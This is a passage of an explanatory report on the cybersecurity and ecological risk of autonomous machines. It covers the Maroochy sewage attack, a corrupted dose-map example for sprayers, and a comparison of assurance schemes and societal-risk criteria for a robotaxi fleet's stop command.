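A stream that loses its insects may need years to recover, and a larger crew does little to speed that up, whereas crews can clear even hundreds of stalled cars within a few days. The usual threat analysis for vehicles rates harm to road users, so it can omit damage to a river.

### How machines reach living things

Sprayers and fertiliser spreaders put chemicals into the landscape on purpose, and a sewage system releases them by accident when its pumps fail. *The Cybersecurity and Operational Resiliency Challenges in Agriculture* (Riashy, 2026) points out that precise spraying depends on satellite positioning accurate to less than an inch. A false position signal can therefore make a sprayer apply the right dose in the wrong place. A ship steered by a false position may run aground and spill its fuel. Dams and sluices change the flow that fish and water insects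 depend on.

Other machines remove living things and can remove the wrong ones. A mature tree felled by mistake takes decades to replace, yet *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (2024) reviewed research on forestry security and found very little of it.

*A global horizon scan of the future impacts of robotics* (Goddard, Davies and colleagues, 2021) lists many more ways that robots could harm ecosystems, gathered from experts on cities and their wildlife. Birds of prey may treat drones as food or as larger rivals. Keeping drones to fixed corridors would spare birds elsewhere, but the corridors could become barriers to migrating species. Robots that climb trees may disturb nests, and pest-control machines may misidentify their targets. Machines that nobody recovers leave behind batteries, heavy metals and plastics. If a whole fleet of drones lost its position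 signal over an estuary, hundreds of batteries could end up in the mud.

Some of these harms can occur without a fault or an attacker. If the same software mows every verge in a city in the same week, animals that live in tall grass have nowhere left to go. The experts worried about this kind of uniform management, which better security would not prevent.

### What the experts could and could not know

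The horizon scan used a version of the Delphi technique, a survey in several rounds that limits the influence of dominant personalities and group pressure. The team invited 480 experts and found others through them, and 170 people from 35 countries took part. In the first round, each participant named two to five ways robots might affect urban nature. The team condensed their 604 statements into 60 opportunities and challenges, and a second round added ten more. Participants then scored all 70, and ten discussion groups and a final workshop narrowed them to 13 opportunities and 15 challenges.

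The highest-scoring opportunities concerned monitoring, such as cheaper surveys of species in places that people cannot easily reach. Participants prioritized fewer of the challenges than of the opportunities. Waste from unrecovered machines ranked near the top among the challenges, along with poor or misread data from robotic surveys.

The scan is useful as a checklist, but its scores are a poor guide to the size of any harm. Participants rated each item from −2 to +2 for likelihood, impact, extent and novelty, and the team ranked items by the share of participants whose total was above zero. Suppose a participant considers a poisoning that would wipe out one stream but is very unlikely. Scores of −2 for likelihood, +2 for impact, −1 for extent and 0 for novelty total −1, so this participant is counted as unconcerned. Ordinary litter rated +1 on every criterion totals 4. This method gives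 lower ranks to rare, severe and local events, which a security assessment most needs to find.

The experts also disagreed about the waste problem. All 29 participants without environmental expertise scored it above zero, compared with 40 of the 55 environmental specialists. The engineers may have known how often machines go missing, or the ecologists may have known of worse pollutants. Only 11 people from the Global South took part in the scoring, so their views carry little statistical weight. Goddard and colleagues left out statements about artificial intelligence and mention security only as a concern that might slow the adoption of self-driving cars.

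They recommended impact evaluations before any phased introduction, followed by long-term monitoring and controlled experiments. Field evidence is still limited. The scan describes the effects of drones on wildlife as well documented, but most of its other items are informed guesses. There appears to be no documented case of an attack on an autonomous machine damaging an ecosystem, so the closest evidence comes from older control systems.

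### Sewage in Queensland, water in Norway

*Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, describes how Vitek Boden attacked the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, a coastal district in Queensland, Australia, in early 2000. Boden had supervised the installation of the system's radio controls for a contractor, then resigned, and the council turned him down for a job. He drove around the district at least 46 times with a stolen radio and control unit, sending commands to pumping stations.

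About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Tofino Security's *Case Profile* reports up to a million litres, and adds that the spill polluted over 500 metres of open drain and reached a tidal canal. An official of the Australian environmental agency said that marine life died and the creek turned black. This statement is the best-known record of the ecological damage, but it doesn't include a count of dead animals or a date of recovery.

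The faults lasted from 9 February to 23 April. Staff first blamed installation mistakes and reinstalled all the software before concluding that somebody was interfering. An investigator then noticed that false messages carried the number of pumping station 14. He gave the real station a new number, so that any further message from "14" had to be a forgery. The intruder then switched to another number. On the last evening, Boden disabled the alarms at four stations. Police who already suspected him stopped his car that night and found the equipment.

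The system treated an average of 35 million litres a day, or about 2.6 billion litres over those 74 days. The spill was 0.03% of that, so a utility that had promised to treat 99.9% of its sewage would have kept its promise even though the creek turned black.

In a milder case in April 2025, intruders got into the controls of a dam at Bremanger, on Norway's west coast, and opened a valve. The head of Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. Roughly 500 litres a second ran out for about four hours before anyone noticed, some 7.2 million litres in all. That is nine times the volume of the Maroochy spill, but it was clean water in a river that could carry it, and no damage was reported. Volume is therefore a poor measure of ecological harm. The lack of reports does not prove there was no damage, because a sudden pulse of water can wash away fish eggs without anyone seeing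 it.

Neither system was autonomous in the sense used here, since the pumps and the valve made no decisions of their own. But with autonomous systems too, equipment that accepts commands from anyone with the right radio or password will release sewage or water as readily as it performs its normal task, and an attack that looks like a fault can continue for weeks. Attacking autonomous systems would take less labour, because one altered file could reach every machine in a fleet, whereas Boden had to drive out again and again.

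### The four parts of an ecological risk assessment

Environmental regulators have a standard method for estimating harm to ecosystems, which they use mainly for pesticides and polluted land. An imaginary insecticide and a small stream can illustrate the method.

The assessor first decides what to protect. "The environment" is too vague to measure, so the assessor names a living thing and one of its properties, such as the number of mayflies in the stream. This choice involves values as well as science. People tend to choose attractive species, and participants in the horizon scan warned that wasps and termites perform important functions but have few defenders.

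The next step is to estimate exposure, the concentration of insecticide that reaches the mayflies. Suppose a sprayer treats 60 hectares of a 100-hectare valley with 1 kg of insecticide per hectare, and the next storm washes 0.5% of it, or 300 g, into the stream. If 10 mm of water runs off the whole valley, the insecticide mixes with 10,000 cubic metres of water, which gives a concentration of 30 micrograms per litre.

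The third part is response, or how the animals react to a given exposure. Suppose laboratory tests show that 100 micrograms per litre kills half of the mayflies. The assessor then characterises the risk by comparing the two figures:

risk quotient = concentration in the water ÷ concentration that harms the test species

Here the quotient is 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3. A regulator would want it well below 1, because half of the mayflies could die at a quotient of 1. This example uses a limit of 0.5. The assessor should also say how uncertain the quotient is, because wild mayflies may be more sensitive than laboratory ones, and a heavier storm may wash off more than 0.5%.

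Pesticide assessments are normally based on the assumption that the machine applies the dose on the label. An attacker can make it apply a different dose, and the assessments include no step for estimating how easy that would be.

### Why this differs from harm to people

Harm to a stream is harder to detect than harm to people, because a person hit by a robotaxi or a dispatcher stuck on hold will usually tell someone. If a pulse of insecticide passes through a stream in a day and an agency samples the water once a month, the sample has about a 3% chance of catching it. A survey of the stream's insects would show the loss of insects for much longer, but surveys require a specialist, and agencies carry out fewer of them.

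Harm to living things also does not rise in proportion to dose. In the example, doubling the insecticide raises the quotient from 0.3 to 0.6, and most of the mayflies may survive, but multiplying it by five raises the quotient to 1.5, and most may die. An assessor who averages doses over a district can miss this harm, because one stream at five times the normal dose and four with none average the same as five streams at the normal dose.

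An ecosystem's recovery depends on what survives nearby. Imagine 50 neighbouring streams, where a poisoned stream takes two years to regain its mayflies from the others. If accidents poison one stream each year, about two streams lack mayflies at any time and the species persists. If an attack poisons all 50 streams at once every 50 years, the average is still one stream poisoned per year, but there may be no mayflies left to recolonise them.

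### Fifty sprayers and a corrupted dose map

A dose map is a file that sets how much a machine applies at each point in a field. Freyhof, Grispos and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating The Implications of Cyberattacks Against Precision Agricultural Equipment*, worked out what would happen if someone altered the doses on a fertiliser applicator. They used a hypothetical 100-acre maize field in Nebraska that needs 11,069 lb of nitrogen during the season.

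In the second of Freyhof and colleagues' three attacks, two strips covering 20 acres get 280% of the correct nitrogen dose and the rest of the field gets too little. Total use falls by only 25 lb, so a farmer who checked the total would find nothing wrong. (The paper says the rest of the field gets 45% of its dose, but the total is correct only if it gets 55%, a cut of 45%.) The harvest shrinks by 4,291 bushels, about a quarter. Freyhof and colleagues measure the losses in money, but their field data also imply that the two strips receive nearly 4,000 lb of nitrogen beyond the correct dose, and rain could wash part of that surplus into the nearest water.

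Suppose 50 autonomous sprayers receive a corrupted map that multiplies the insecticide dose by five. Each covers 10 hectares an hour, and six hours pass before anyone notices, so the fleet treats 50 × 10 × 6 = 3,000 hectares. Each hectare gets 4 kg too much, a total excess of 12,000 kg. If every sprayer works in its own valley like the one above, 50 streams reach a risk quotient of 1.5.

The operator could have used any of three controls. A physical limit, such as a narrow fitting in the supply line, could have capped the flow at 1.5 times normal. An independent flow meter could have compared the actual dose with the label and stopped the machine within 12 minutes. The operator could also have sent each new batch of maps to five sprayers first and to the other 45 a day later.

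| Control | Hectares overdosed | Excess insecticide | Streams above the limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 12,000 kg | 50 |
| Physical limit at 1.5 times the normal flow | 3,000 | 1,500 kg | 0 |
| Independent meter, stops within 12 minutes | 100 | 400 kg | 0 |
| Five sprayers first, the rest a day later | 300 | 1,200 kg | 5 |

The meter cuts the excess most, by 97%. It cuts more than the physical limit does as long as it stops the sprayers within 45 minutes. The physical limit leaves every field somewhat overdosed, but keeps each stream at 0.45, just under the threshold. Using both cuts the excess further, to 50 kg if the meter also reacts to a dose of 1.5 times normal.

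Staggered delivery does fairly well in the table only on the assumption that somebody notices the problem within a day. That is realistic for stalled cars, but an insecticide overdose may leave the crop looking healthy. If the first sign is a dead stream a week later, the other 45 sprayers will already have used the same map. Delay is also a bigger problem for farmers than for a taxi company, because the weather may allow only a few days for spraying. Staggering is worthwhile on a farm mainly when a meter measures how much the first machines spray.

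Of the two better controls, the narrow fitting is easier to prove effective. An inspector can test it with a bucket and a stopwatch, and no software can widen it. The meter needs a security argument showing that it gets the correct dose from somewhere other than the corrupted map, and that an intruder who controls the machine's internal network cannot forge its readings. It must also check the dose hectare by hectare, because the Nebraska attack would pass any check on totals. An official who doubts the evidence for the meter may reasonably insist on the fitting, even though the meter performs better in theory.

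Neither control would stop a map that keeps the normal dose but omits the unsprayed strip beside the stream. At the normal 1 kg per hectare, spray that lands directly on water 30 cm deep produces a concentration of about 333 micrograms per litre, a quotient of 3.3. That is more than twice the result of the fivefold overdose on land, though flowing water would soon dilute it. To prevent this, each machine needs a separate record of waterways that no dose map can override. A false satellite position could still cause the machine to spray the stream.

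The example depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes, for instance, that the sprayers refill themselves. A person refilling the tanks would probably notice that they were emptying five times as fast as expected and ask why. The 0.5% washed off by the storm is also an assumption, and the real share varies with the chemical, the slope and the weather. The ranking of the controls is more reliable than any single figure, but an operator should redo the calculations with local data.

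### Whether the farm machinery standard counts nature

These machines will soon have their own cybersecurity standard, ISO 24882, which covers tractors, farm machinery, forestry machines and earth-movers. The vote on the draft closed in March 2026, and CEN's *Agricultural machinery, tractors, and earth-moving machinery* (2025) lists a publication date of July 2027. As in the standard for road vehicles, manufacturers will have to identify damage scenarios and rate their impact.

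The public summaries do not show whether that rating includes environmental damage. CEN's preview gives the heading of the impact clause but not its criteria. Other evidence suggests that the rating does not include it. BSI's *BS EN ISO 24882 Agricultural machinery, tractors, and earth-moving machinery* describes the scope as "risks to the user", which would exclude damage to a neighbour's stream. According to Riashy, the draft draws on the road vehicle standard, which has no impact category for the environment. The older safety standard for farm machines, ISO 4254-1:2013, also excludes environmental hazards, as ANSI's *Safety Standards for Agricultural Machinery* notes.

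A manufacturer might count some ecological harm as a financial loss to the farmer, but the two can differ enormously. In the Nebraska attack with the 280% strips, the farmer's fertiliser bill falls by $27.50 while thousands of pounds of surplus nitrogen go onto 20 acres. That attack would still be rated as financially serious because of the lost harvest. But an insecticide overdose that didn't damage the crop would cost the farmer little more than the extra chemical, even if it did serious ecological harm.

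The draft's scope also excludes back-end services, except for remote data processing that the product needs to work. BSI gives remote precision farming as an example of this exception, so whether a service that produces dose maps falls within the standard depends on how the manufacturer describes it. The technical clauses in CEN's preview cover secure updates, access control, logging and anomaly detection. A physical limit on what a machine can discharge does not appear in any of their headings, although it is the only control in the example that an intruder cannot switch off remotely.

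Riashy says most farm equipment stays in service for 20 to 40 years, often without a connection, and that many machines never receive a software update. A fitting in the supply line suits these machines better than a software patch does.

An official who has to judge a sprayer before the standard is published can ask the manufacturer what impact rating it gave to a corrupted dose map, and whether that rating would change if the field drained into a trout stream. If the rating would not change, the manufacturer has counted only the farmer's losses.

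## Choosing the level of assurance to require

Once an official knows what harm a corrupted dose map or a stalled fleet could cause, the next decision is how much evidence to require before the machines are deployed. Four industries have schemes for turning a description of the risk into a graded requirement. The schemes are based on different factors, and the differences are easiest to see when all four are applied to the same function.

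The function here is the stop command of the imaginary operator with 1,000 robotaxis. The operator needs it to take cars off the road when they develop a dangerous fault. An attacker could forge the command to block a city's streets, or suppress it to keep faulty cars moving.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria, or ISO/IEC 15408, is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards. It has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, and the 2026 edition keeps them all. *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (SIST, 2026), the Slovenian edition of Part 5, lists only revised terminology and corrected mistakes as the main changes. Whoever orders the evaluation chooses a level by weighing the value of what the product protects, the likely attackers and the cost, as there is no formula for deriving the level from the risk.

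At EAL1, evaluators test the product against its specification and search public sources for known weaknesses. They can do both without the developer's help. From EAL2 upward, the developer provides design information and its own test results. At EAL4, the evaluators also examine the code that implements the security functions. EAL5 adds a design description in a semi-formal notation, and EAL6 adds a mathematical model of selected security policies. At EAL7, the evaluators confirm all of the developer's test results instead of a sample.

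Each level from EAL2 upwards also specifies the attackers that the product must resist. In the previous edition, Common Criteria (2022), these attackers have "basic" attack potential at EAL2 and EAL3, "enhanced-basic" at EAL4, "moderate" at EAL5 and "high" at EAL6 and EAL7. A product at EAL7 therefore must resist the same class of attacker as one at EAL6, and the buyer's extra money mostly buys better evidence.

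The scheme suits the part of each car that checks whether a stop command is genuine, because that part is small and has a clear boundary. An official who expects organised criminals might ask for EAL5. The 2022 text describes EAL4 as the highest level that developers can probably afford to reach with an existing product, so the official should ask for EAL5 before the operator designs the car.

Evaluation at one of the standard's seven levels suits the rest of the fleet badly. It covers one version of one product, while a fleet's software keeps changing. None of the levels includes the standard's own requirements for fixing reported flaws, so an official has to add them by name. Evaluating the car's checking module also can't show whether an intruder has stolen a dispatcher's account.

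The standard does have packages for systems built from separately evaluated parts. Part 3, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), lists vulnerability analyses for such systems, but even the strictest covers only attackers with enhanced-basic attack potential, the same level as EAL4. BSI describes a planned standard that would help evaluators apply Common Criteria to devices in connected vehicles, which may make the criteria fit single devices better.

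### IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems, such as those in factories and waterworks. Its security levels describe the attacker that the system should withstand:

- SL 1: casual or accidental misuse.
- SL 2: deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation.
- SL 3: sophisticated means, moderate resources and skills specific to control systems.
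- SL 4: sophisticated means, extensive resources, the same specialist skills and high motivation.

The company divides its system into zones of equipment with similar needs and sets a target level for each zone from a risk assessment. Within a zone, it can set different targets for seven kinds of protection, including user authentication, data integrity, confidentiality and availability. For the stop command, the company might choose SL 4 for integrity and SL 1 for confidentiality, because it does little harm if outsiders learn that someone sent a stop.

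Higher levels require more protective functions. At SL 1, the system has to identify and authenticate its users. SL 2 requires a unique identity for each person, SL 3 adds a second proof of identity for anyone who connects over an untrusted network, and SL 4 requires that second proof on every network. SL 4 also requires two people to approve actions with serious consequences.

Two-person approval would stop an intruder with one stolen account from halting the fleet. But the standard cautions against it where safety depends on an immediate response, as in an emergency shutdown, and stopping faulty cars may be such a case. The operator could let one person stop a single car immediately and require two people to stop more than ten.

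These levels grade protection. A company can install everything SL 4 lists and still have little proof that any of it works, so an official who demands only a security level hasn't asked for assurance. A separate part of the family of standards rates the maturity of the supplier's development process, which partly fills this gap. The standard also assumes a plant whose owner controls the site. The operator's servers are in a similar setting, but its cars drive on public streets, which it doesn't control.

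### Cybersecurity Assurance Levels

The road vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434 has its own scheme, the Cybersecurity Assurance Level (CAL). itemis' *CAL (Cybersecurity Assurance Level)* explains that the level determines how rigorously a company carries out and demonstrates its security work, while the risk analysis determines which protective measures to use. The 2021 standard has four levels in an optional annex, and *Implementation of Automotive Cybersecurity Assurance Level* (2026) still uses them. The working group has cut the number to three (Basic, Intermediate and Advanced) in the separate ISO/SAE PAS 8475.

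That document is late. Krzeszewski (2024), in *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS, & PWI 8477 V&V*, expected it to be published in October 2025, and Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected it in early 2026. The ISO/SAE text dated July 2026 was still a draft, so an official can use its ideas but can't yet cite it as a finished specification.

The level depends on the impact rating from the threat analysis and on the attack vector, meaning how close the attacker has to get. Companies may add other fixed factors, such as the number of barriers between a component and the internet, if they justify them. Lightman, in *Overview of PAS 8475*, says the level should be based on stable factors rather than on risk, which can change over time. A newly published attack therefore doesn't change the level, even if it raises the feasibility rating from very low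 to high.

A higher level requires a wider range of checks or more thorough ones. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) gives an example from the draft, in which a company can widen its testing by adding simulated attacks or random malformed inputs. Wooderson also proposes tying the level to the assessor's independence. CAL1 would need no security assessment. At CAL2, the assessor could not report to the same direct superior as the developers. At CAL3, the assessor could still work for the same company but would come from outside the developers' department, with separate management, resources and release authority.

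The draft specifies the strength of protection separately, as a targeted attack feasibility (TAF), which is how feasible an attack should be once the controls are in place. TAF 1 means medium feasibility, TAF 2 low and TAF 3 very low. In Lightman's example, a carmaker gives a supplier a target of TAF 1 for one communication path, without having to reveal the design of the whole vehicle. The operator could likewise ask the supplier of its stop-command receiver for CAL3 and TAF 3.

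The stop command arrives over the phone network, so it scores highest for attack vector. Brake failure at speed has a severe impact, but a controlled halt endangers a passenger or the driver behind much less, so an analyst might rate its impact moderate or major. The stop command could then get a lower assurance level than the brakes, even though its misuse could block a city.

The scheme also covers little of what happens after a car is on the road. In the version that Krzeszewski presented in December 2024, the level applied to development and validation but not to the standard's clauses on continuous monitoring, production, operation and decommissioning. A fleet with the highest CAL would therefore have no stricter duty to watch for intruders than one with the lowest.

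### SORA

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) comes from JARUS, a group of aviation authorities. Regulators use it for drone flights that are too risky for a general permission but don't need the full certification that a passenger aircraft does.

The analyst first looks up a ground risk class. In version 2.5, a drone up to a metre across, flying no faster than 25 metres a second, gets class 3 over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre and class 5 over a suburb with 1,000. Measures that reduce harm on the ground can lower this class. An air risk class from a to d reflects the chance of meeting other aircraft. The two classes together give one of six levels, SAIL I to SAIL VI. In class b airspace, the drone gets SAIL II over the farmland and SAIL IV over the suburb. If the final ground risk class is above 7, the operator must seek full certification.

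The level determines how firmly the operator must meet a list of objectives on matters such as maintenance and crew training. At low assurance, the operator only has to declare that it meets an objective. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, and high assurance requires a competent third party to check the claim. SORA also requires stronger proof that the drone can't stray into the area next to the flight if that area is crowded.

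The table's ground risk classes mean little for a robotaxi, because they describe aircraft that fall on people and do not account for attackers. In San Francisco, which has roughly 7,000 people per square kilometre, a five-metre vehicle at city speeds would get class 8, which is beyond SAIL VI. The level of assurance should still depend on the surroundings, as it does in the table. A stop command deserves more assurance where cars would halt outside a hospital than where they would halt in a retail park.

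### When the fleet grows

Suppose the fleet grows from ten cars to 20,000, all with the same software and the same stop command. The table shows how each scheme responds.

| Scheme | What sets the level | Plausible result for the stop command | Effect of growth to 20,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The buyer's judgement of assets, attackers and cost | EAL5 for the module that checks the command | None by rule; the buyer may choose a higher level |
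| IEC 62443 | A risk assessment for each zone | SL 4 for integrity on the servers | None by rule; higher if the company's own impact scale counts cars |
| CAL (draft) | Impact on a road user and attack vector | CAL2 or CAL3 | None; an analyst could argue for it as an extra factor |
| SORA | Size and speed of the drone, people below and nearby, other aircraft | Outside the scheme's purpose | None; the density table has no entry for the number of machines |

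No scheme uses the number of machines as an input, and none automatically raises the level when one fault would stop them all. Krzeszewski's open-ended list of optional factors for the CAL includes exposure, accessibility and operating environment, but not fleet size. Adding fleet size would fit poorly with Lightman's preference for stable factors, because fleets grow. An operator could avoid this problem by using the size of the largest fleet it plans to run.

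A simple extra rule would cover the gap better than a new scheme. The official asks how many cars in one district a single command, account or update can stop before a person can intervene. If that many stopped cars would block the district, the operator rates the impact as severe, regardless of the effect on any one passenger. Under the CAL scheme, this would move the stop command to the top level. The rule would also give operators a reason to limit the command's reach, because a command that can stop only five cars would not need the higher rating.

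### How much risk may remain

An assurance level determines how thoroughly the operator has to look for weaknesses. How much risk the public should accept afterwards is a separate decision, for which officials have three main criteria.

British safety regulation requires operators to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose that requiring two people to approve a stop command costs £2 million a year, including staff, and prevents an average of 0.2 deaths a year. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the benefit is £400,000 a year and the cost is five times the benefit. Regulators and analysts have used limits on this ratio, called disproportion factors, from about 2 to 10, with higher factors for more serious risks. The operator would have to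 adopt the measure under a factor of 10 but not under a factor of 2. However, the figure of 0.2 deaths rests on a guess about how often attackers will succeed, so the calculation can't show whether the measure is required.

Parity with a competent human driver is easier to explain, and British law on automated vehicles uses a version of it. Road accidents in America kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. Waymo's mileage in early 2026 implies about 69,000 miles a year for each car, so a fleet of 20,000 would drive 1.4 billion miles a year. At the average American rate, about 17 people would die each year. That average includes drunk and reckless drivers, and a competent driver should do better, so the standard is stricter than the average, but nobody has settled by how much.

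Parity with human drivers doesn't distinguish seventeen deaths in separate crashes over a year from seventeen deaths in one afternoon. It also compares only crashes, so it may not count a patient who dies because robotaxis blocked the ambulance. Human drivers don't provide a useful standard for that kind of failure, because thousands of them don't stop at the same moment on the same instruction.

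### Frequency–number curves

The third yardstick is for societal risk, the risk of events that harm many people at once. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed that the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The limit is for a single major industrial activity, such as one chemical works. An operator below the limit must still reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

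The risk to each individual can look acceptable even when the risk to society is far too high. In a city of 800,000 people, an event that kills 80 once a century gives each resident a yearly risk of death of one in a million, which HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But the event happens 50 times as often as the criterion for societal risk allows.

A frequency–number (F–N) curve extends the criterion to events of other sizes. It plots F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people, against N. The usual extension is a straight line on logarithmic axes through HSE's point:

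F(N) = 0.01 / N

At N = 50 this gives 0.0002, or once in 5,000 years. An event ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare. The Netherlands has used a steeper line for sites with dangerous substances, F(N) = 0.001 / N², which requires such an event to be a hundred times as rare.

| Deaths in one event | British line: at most once in | Dutch line: at most once in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
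| 50 or more | 5,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| 100 or more | 10,000 years | 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | 100,000 years | 1 billion years |

The gap at 1,000 deaths is a factor of 10,000. It comes from a political judgement about how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones, and engineering evidence cannot resolve it.

Neither line works for ordinary crashes. At N = 1, the British line allows one fatal accident a century, a limit that would rule out any robotaxi fleet and all human drivers. An official can use parity for crashes and keep the curve for events that kill dozens of people.

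A stalled fleet could contribute to such an event in an earthquake. Suppose an earthquake in which blocked streets could cost 50 lives strikes the city once in 50 years, and its first 12 hours are critical. Suppose also that a server fault stalls the fleet for two hours once a year. If the two are independent, they overlap when the fault begins within a particular 14-hour period, so the yearly frequency is

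1 × (1/50) × (14/8,760) ≈ 0.00003

This is about once in 31,000 years, well within the limit. But earthquakes also cut electricity and phone links. If one earthquake in two stalls the fleet badly enough to cause 50 deaths, this happens once a century, which is 50 times too often. To meet the criterion, the fleet must fail this way in at most one earthquake in 100. Engineers can work towards that figure, for instance by testing whether the cars clear the streets without power, phone links or remote agents.

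The same reasoning fails for an attacker, because an attacker can wait for the earthquake. Here the operator has more control over N than over F. If no single command can reach enough cars to block a district, the attack is unlikely to kill 50 people, however often someone tries it.

### Should the level rise with deployment?

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of an American workshop series, warns that overly weak assurance requirements put the public at risk now, while overly strong ones keep people safe today but may stifle innovation and leave society exposed to future shocks. The report does not say where the balance lies, and people who have to choose a level disagree about it.

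Some people want stricter assurance levels for larger fleets because one shared flaw can stop every car at once. Opponents reply that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. If robotaxis cause half as many deaths per mile as human drivers and replace human driving mile for mile, a fleet of 20,000 would save about eight lives a year, and a six-month delay for more testing would mean about four more deaths.

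In the earthquake example, a fleet that stalls in every second earthquake has almost a 10% chance of contributing to a 50-death event over ten years. If the six months of extra work brought the fleet within HSE's limit, the chance would fall to 0.2%. By this rough estimate, the work would save an average of 4.7 lives, compared with 4.2 lost to the delay. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the assumptions, so the expected number of deaths alone can't show which choice is better. Someone who thinks a disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths will favour the delay.

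The choice is also less stark than the calculation makes it look. Limiting the stop command to a few cars per district might take weeks, while proving that a fleet-wide command is secure might take a year. The delay argument is strong against a rule that holds back every car until all the evidence is complete, but weak against requiring strict assurance for the few functions that all the cars share.

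Consent is harder to quantify. A passenger chooses to ride, but a person waiting for an ambulance bears the risk without choosing it or benefiting from the ride. Topcu and colleagues expect autonomy to affect groups of people unevenly. Pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, as opponents of stricter levels point out, but HSE already gives more protection to people who haven't accepted a risk. It sets a limit of one death per 10,000 people a year for the public, compared with one per 1,000 for workers. Applying a similar distinction to bystanders would not be a new principle, though it leaves open how much stricter their protection should be.

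Some harm may also be irreversible, such as the loss of insects from every stream in a region. But delaying precise sprayers can harm nature too, since they may use less insecticide than the machines they replace. This is a good argument for allowing them, but it does little to justify leaving out a limit on what they can discharge.

Opponents also object that high levels favour large companies. Wooderson lists the common complaints that independent evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to scale to the variety of vehicle parts. A $2 million evaluation costs $100 per car for a fleet of 20,000 and $40,000 per car for a fleet of 50. The objection applies to requiring a single high level of everyone. If the required level rose with fleet size, the 50-car operator would not need the expensive evaluation yet. Suppliers can reduce the cost further by having a shared component evaluated once and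 letting their customers reuse the result, which Wooderson counts among the benefits of evaluation.

An operator might avoid a threshold by keeping each subsidiary just below it. But if ten companies each run 100 cars on the same driving software, a flaw in that software can affect all 1,000 cars, just as it could if one company ran them. The count should therefore include all systems that share the same software or service, regardless of which company runs them.

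Supporters of fixed levels are most troubled by the objection that the numbers are falsely precise. Nobody can observe a frequency of "once in 5,000 years", though it sounds like a measurement, and an analyst can often get under the limit by changing one assumption. In the earthquake example, replacing independence with a shared cause raised the estimated frequency more than 300-fold. The numbers for CAL and EAL are openly judgements, but they too can lead a company to aim for a number instead of asking whether its system is secure enough. Supporters reply that without a fixed level, an official has to negotiate with every operator, and well-funded operators are good at negotiating. A level with published reasons is easier to defend, and others can challenge the reasons.

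### Constraints instead of a total

All the calculations above let a reduction in one kind of harm offset an increase in another. Philip Koopman, quoted earlier on the San Francisco blackout, and William Widen, a legal scholar, object to this. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) summarises their view that safety means satisfying a set of constraints rather than optimising risk reduction. One of the constraints is typically sufficient risk reduction in the traditional sense, and others cover societal risks, law and ethics.

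A robotaxi fleet that saves eight lives a year but regularly blocks fire engines is a clear success if safety is measured as a single total. Under the constraint view, it is unsafe until it also stays out of the way of emergency vehicles, however many lives it saves elsewhere. The constraint view is closer to how cities judge robotaxis, and it gives a person waiting for an ambulance a separate claim to protection.

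Constraints still need limits, because no vehicle, with or without a driver, can meet a rule such as "never delay an ambulance". Once the official relaxes it to "no more than one delay of two minutes per million miles", they are again judging how much risk is acceptable. Constraints can also conflict, as when a car must either wait at a dark junction or cross without confirmation. The official then has to decide which constraint takes priority, and that requires some comparison of the harms.

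McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the Norwegian classification society DNV, turned the idea into a method while assessing the navigation system of an autonomous ferry. They first tried to build one complete assurance case for safe navigation, but found this impractical. The case needed too many connected steps, and the parties who shared responsibility did not necessarily want to show one another all their details.

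Their solution is to divide the system into modules with a contract for each:

K = (A, G)

G is a guarantee about how the module behaves, and A is the set of assumptions about its surroundings under which the guarantee holds. The ferry, for example, guarantees a safe distance from obstacles, which its planning software can maintain only if another module supplies the obstacles' correct positions. The links between one module's guarantees and another's assumptions are called refinements. The analyst can check each contract separately by asking whether the guarantee could fail even if every assumption is true. Each link can also be checked separately, by asking whether the supplying module could keep its guarantee while the receiving module's assumption is false.

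The stop command might have these contracts:

| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's server | Each staff account is under its owner's control | Two accounts approve every command to more than ten cars |
| Car | Every command from the server is legitimate, and there is space to park nearby | The car leaves the traffic lane before it stops |
| Fleet | Every car leaves the traffic lane | A stop command never blocks a district |
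| City | Its messages reach the operator | The operator knows which streets to keep clear |

Asking about links reveals a weakness that separate checks of the server and the car would miss. If an intruder steals two staff accounts and uses them to approve a command, the server's guarantee that two accounts approved the command still holds, but the car's assumption that the command is legitimate is false.

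The method can also reveal the effect of fleet size, which the level schemes don't account for. One car can usually find a space to park. If 50 cars in the same few streets receive the command together, they compete for the same spaces, so the assumption that each can park no longer holds. The fleet-wide guarantee then fails, even though no car is defective and nobody has changed the software. The official can ask the operator to state the number of cars per district up to which the assumption holds, and treat that number as a constraint.

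McGeorge and Glomsrud go further and reject prescribed levels of rigour. Such schemes rely on past experience to show that a given level is enough, but McGeorge and Glomsrud argue that technology and its uses now change too fast for this. They would judge directly whether each argument is strong and objective. If it is, they would accept the rigour behind it as sufficient; otherwise the operator would have to do more work. They also decline to assign numerical probabilities to confidence in an argument, because they see no objective way to choose them.

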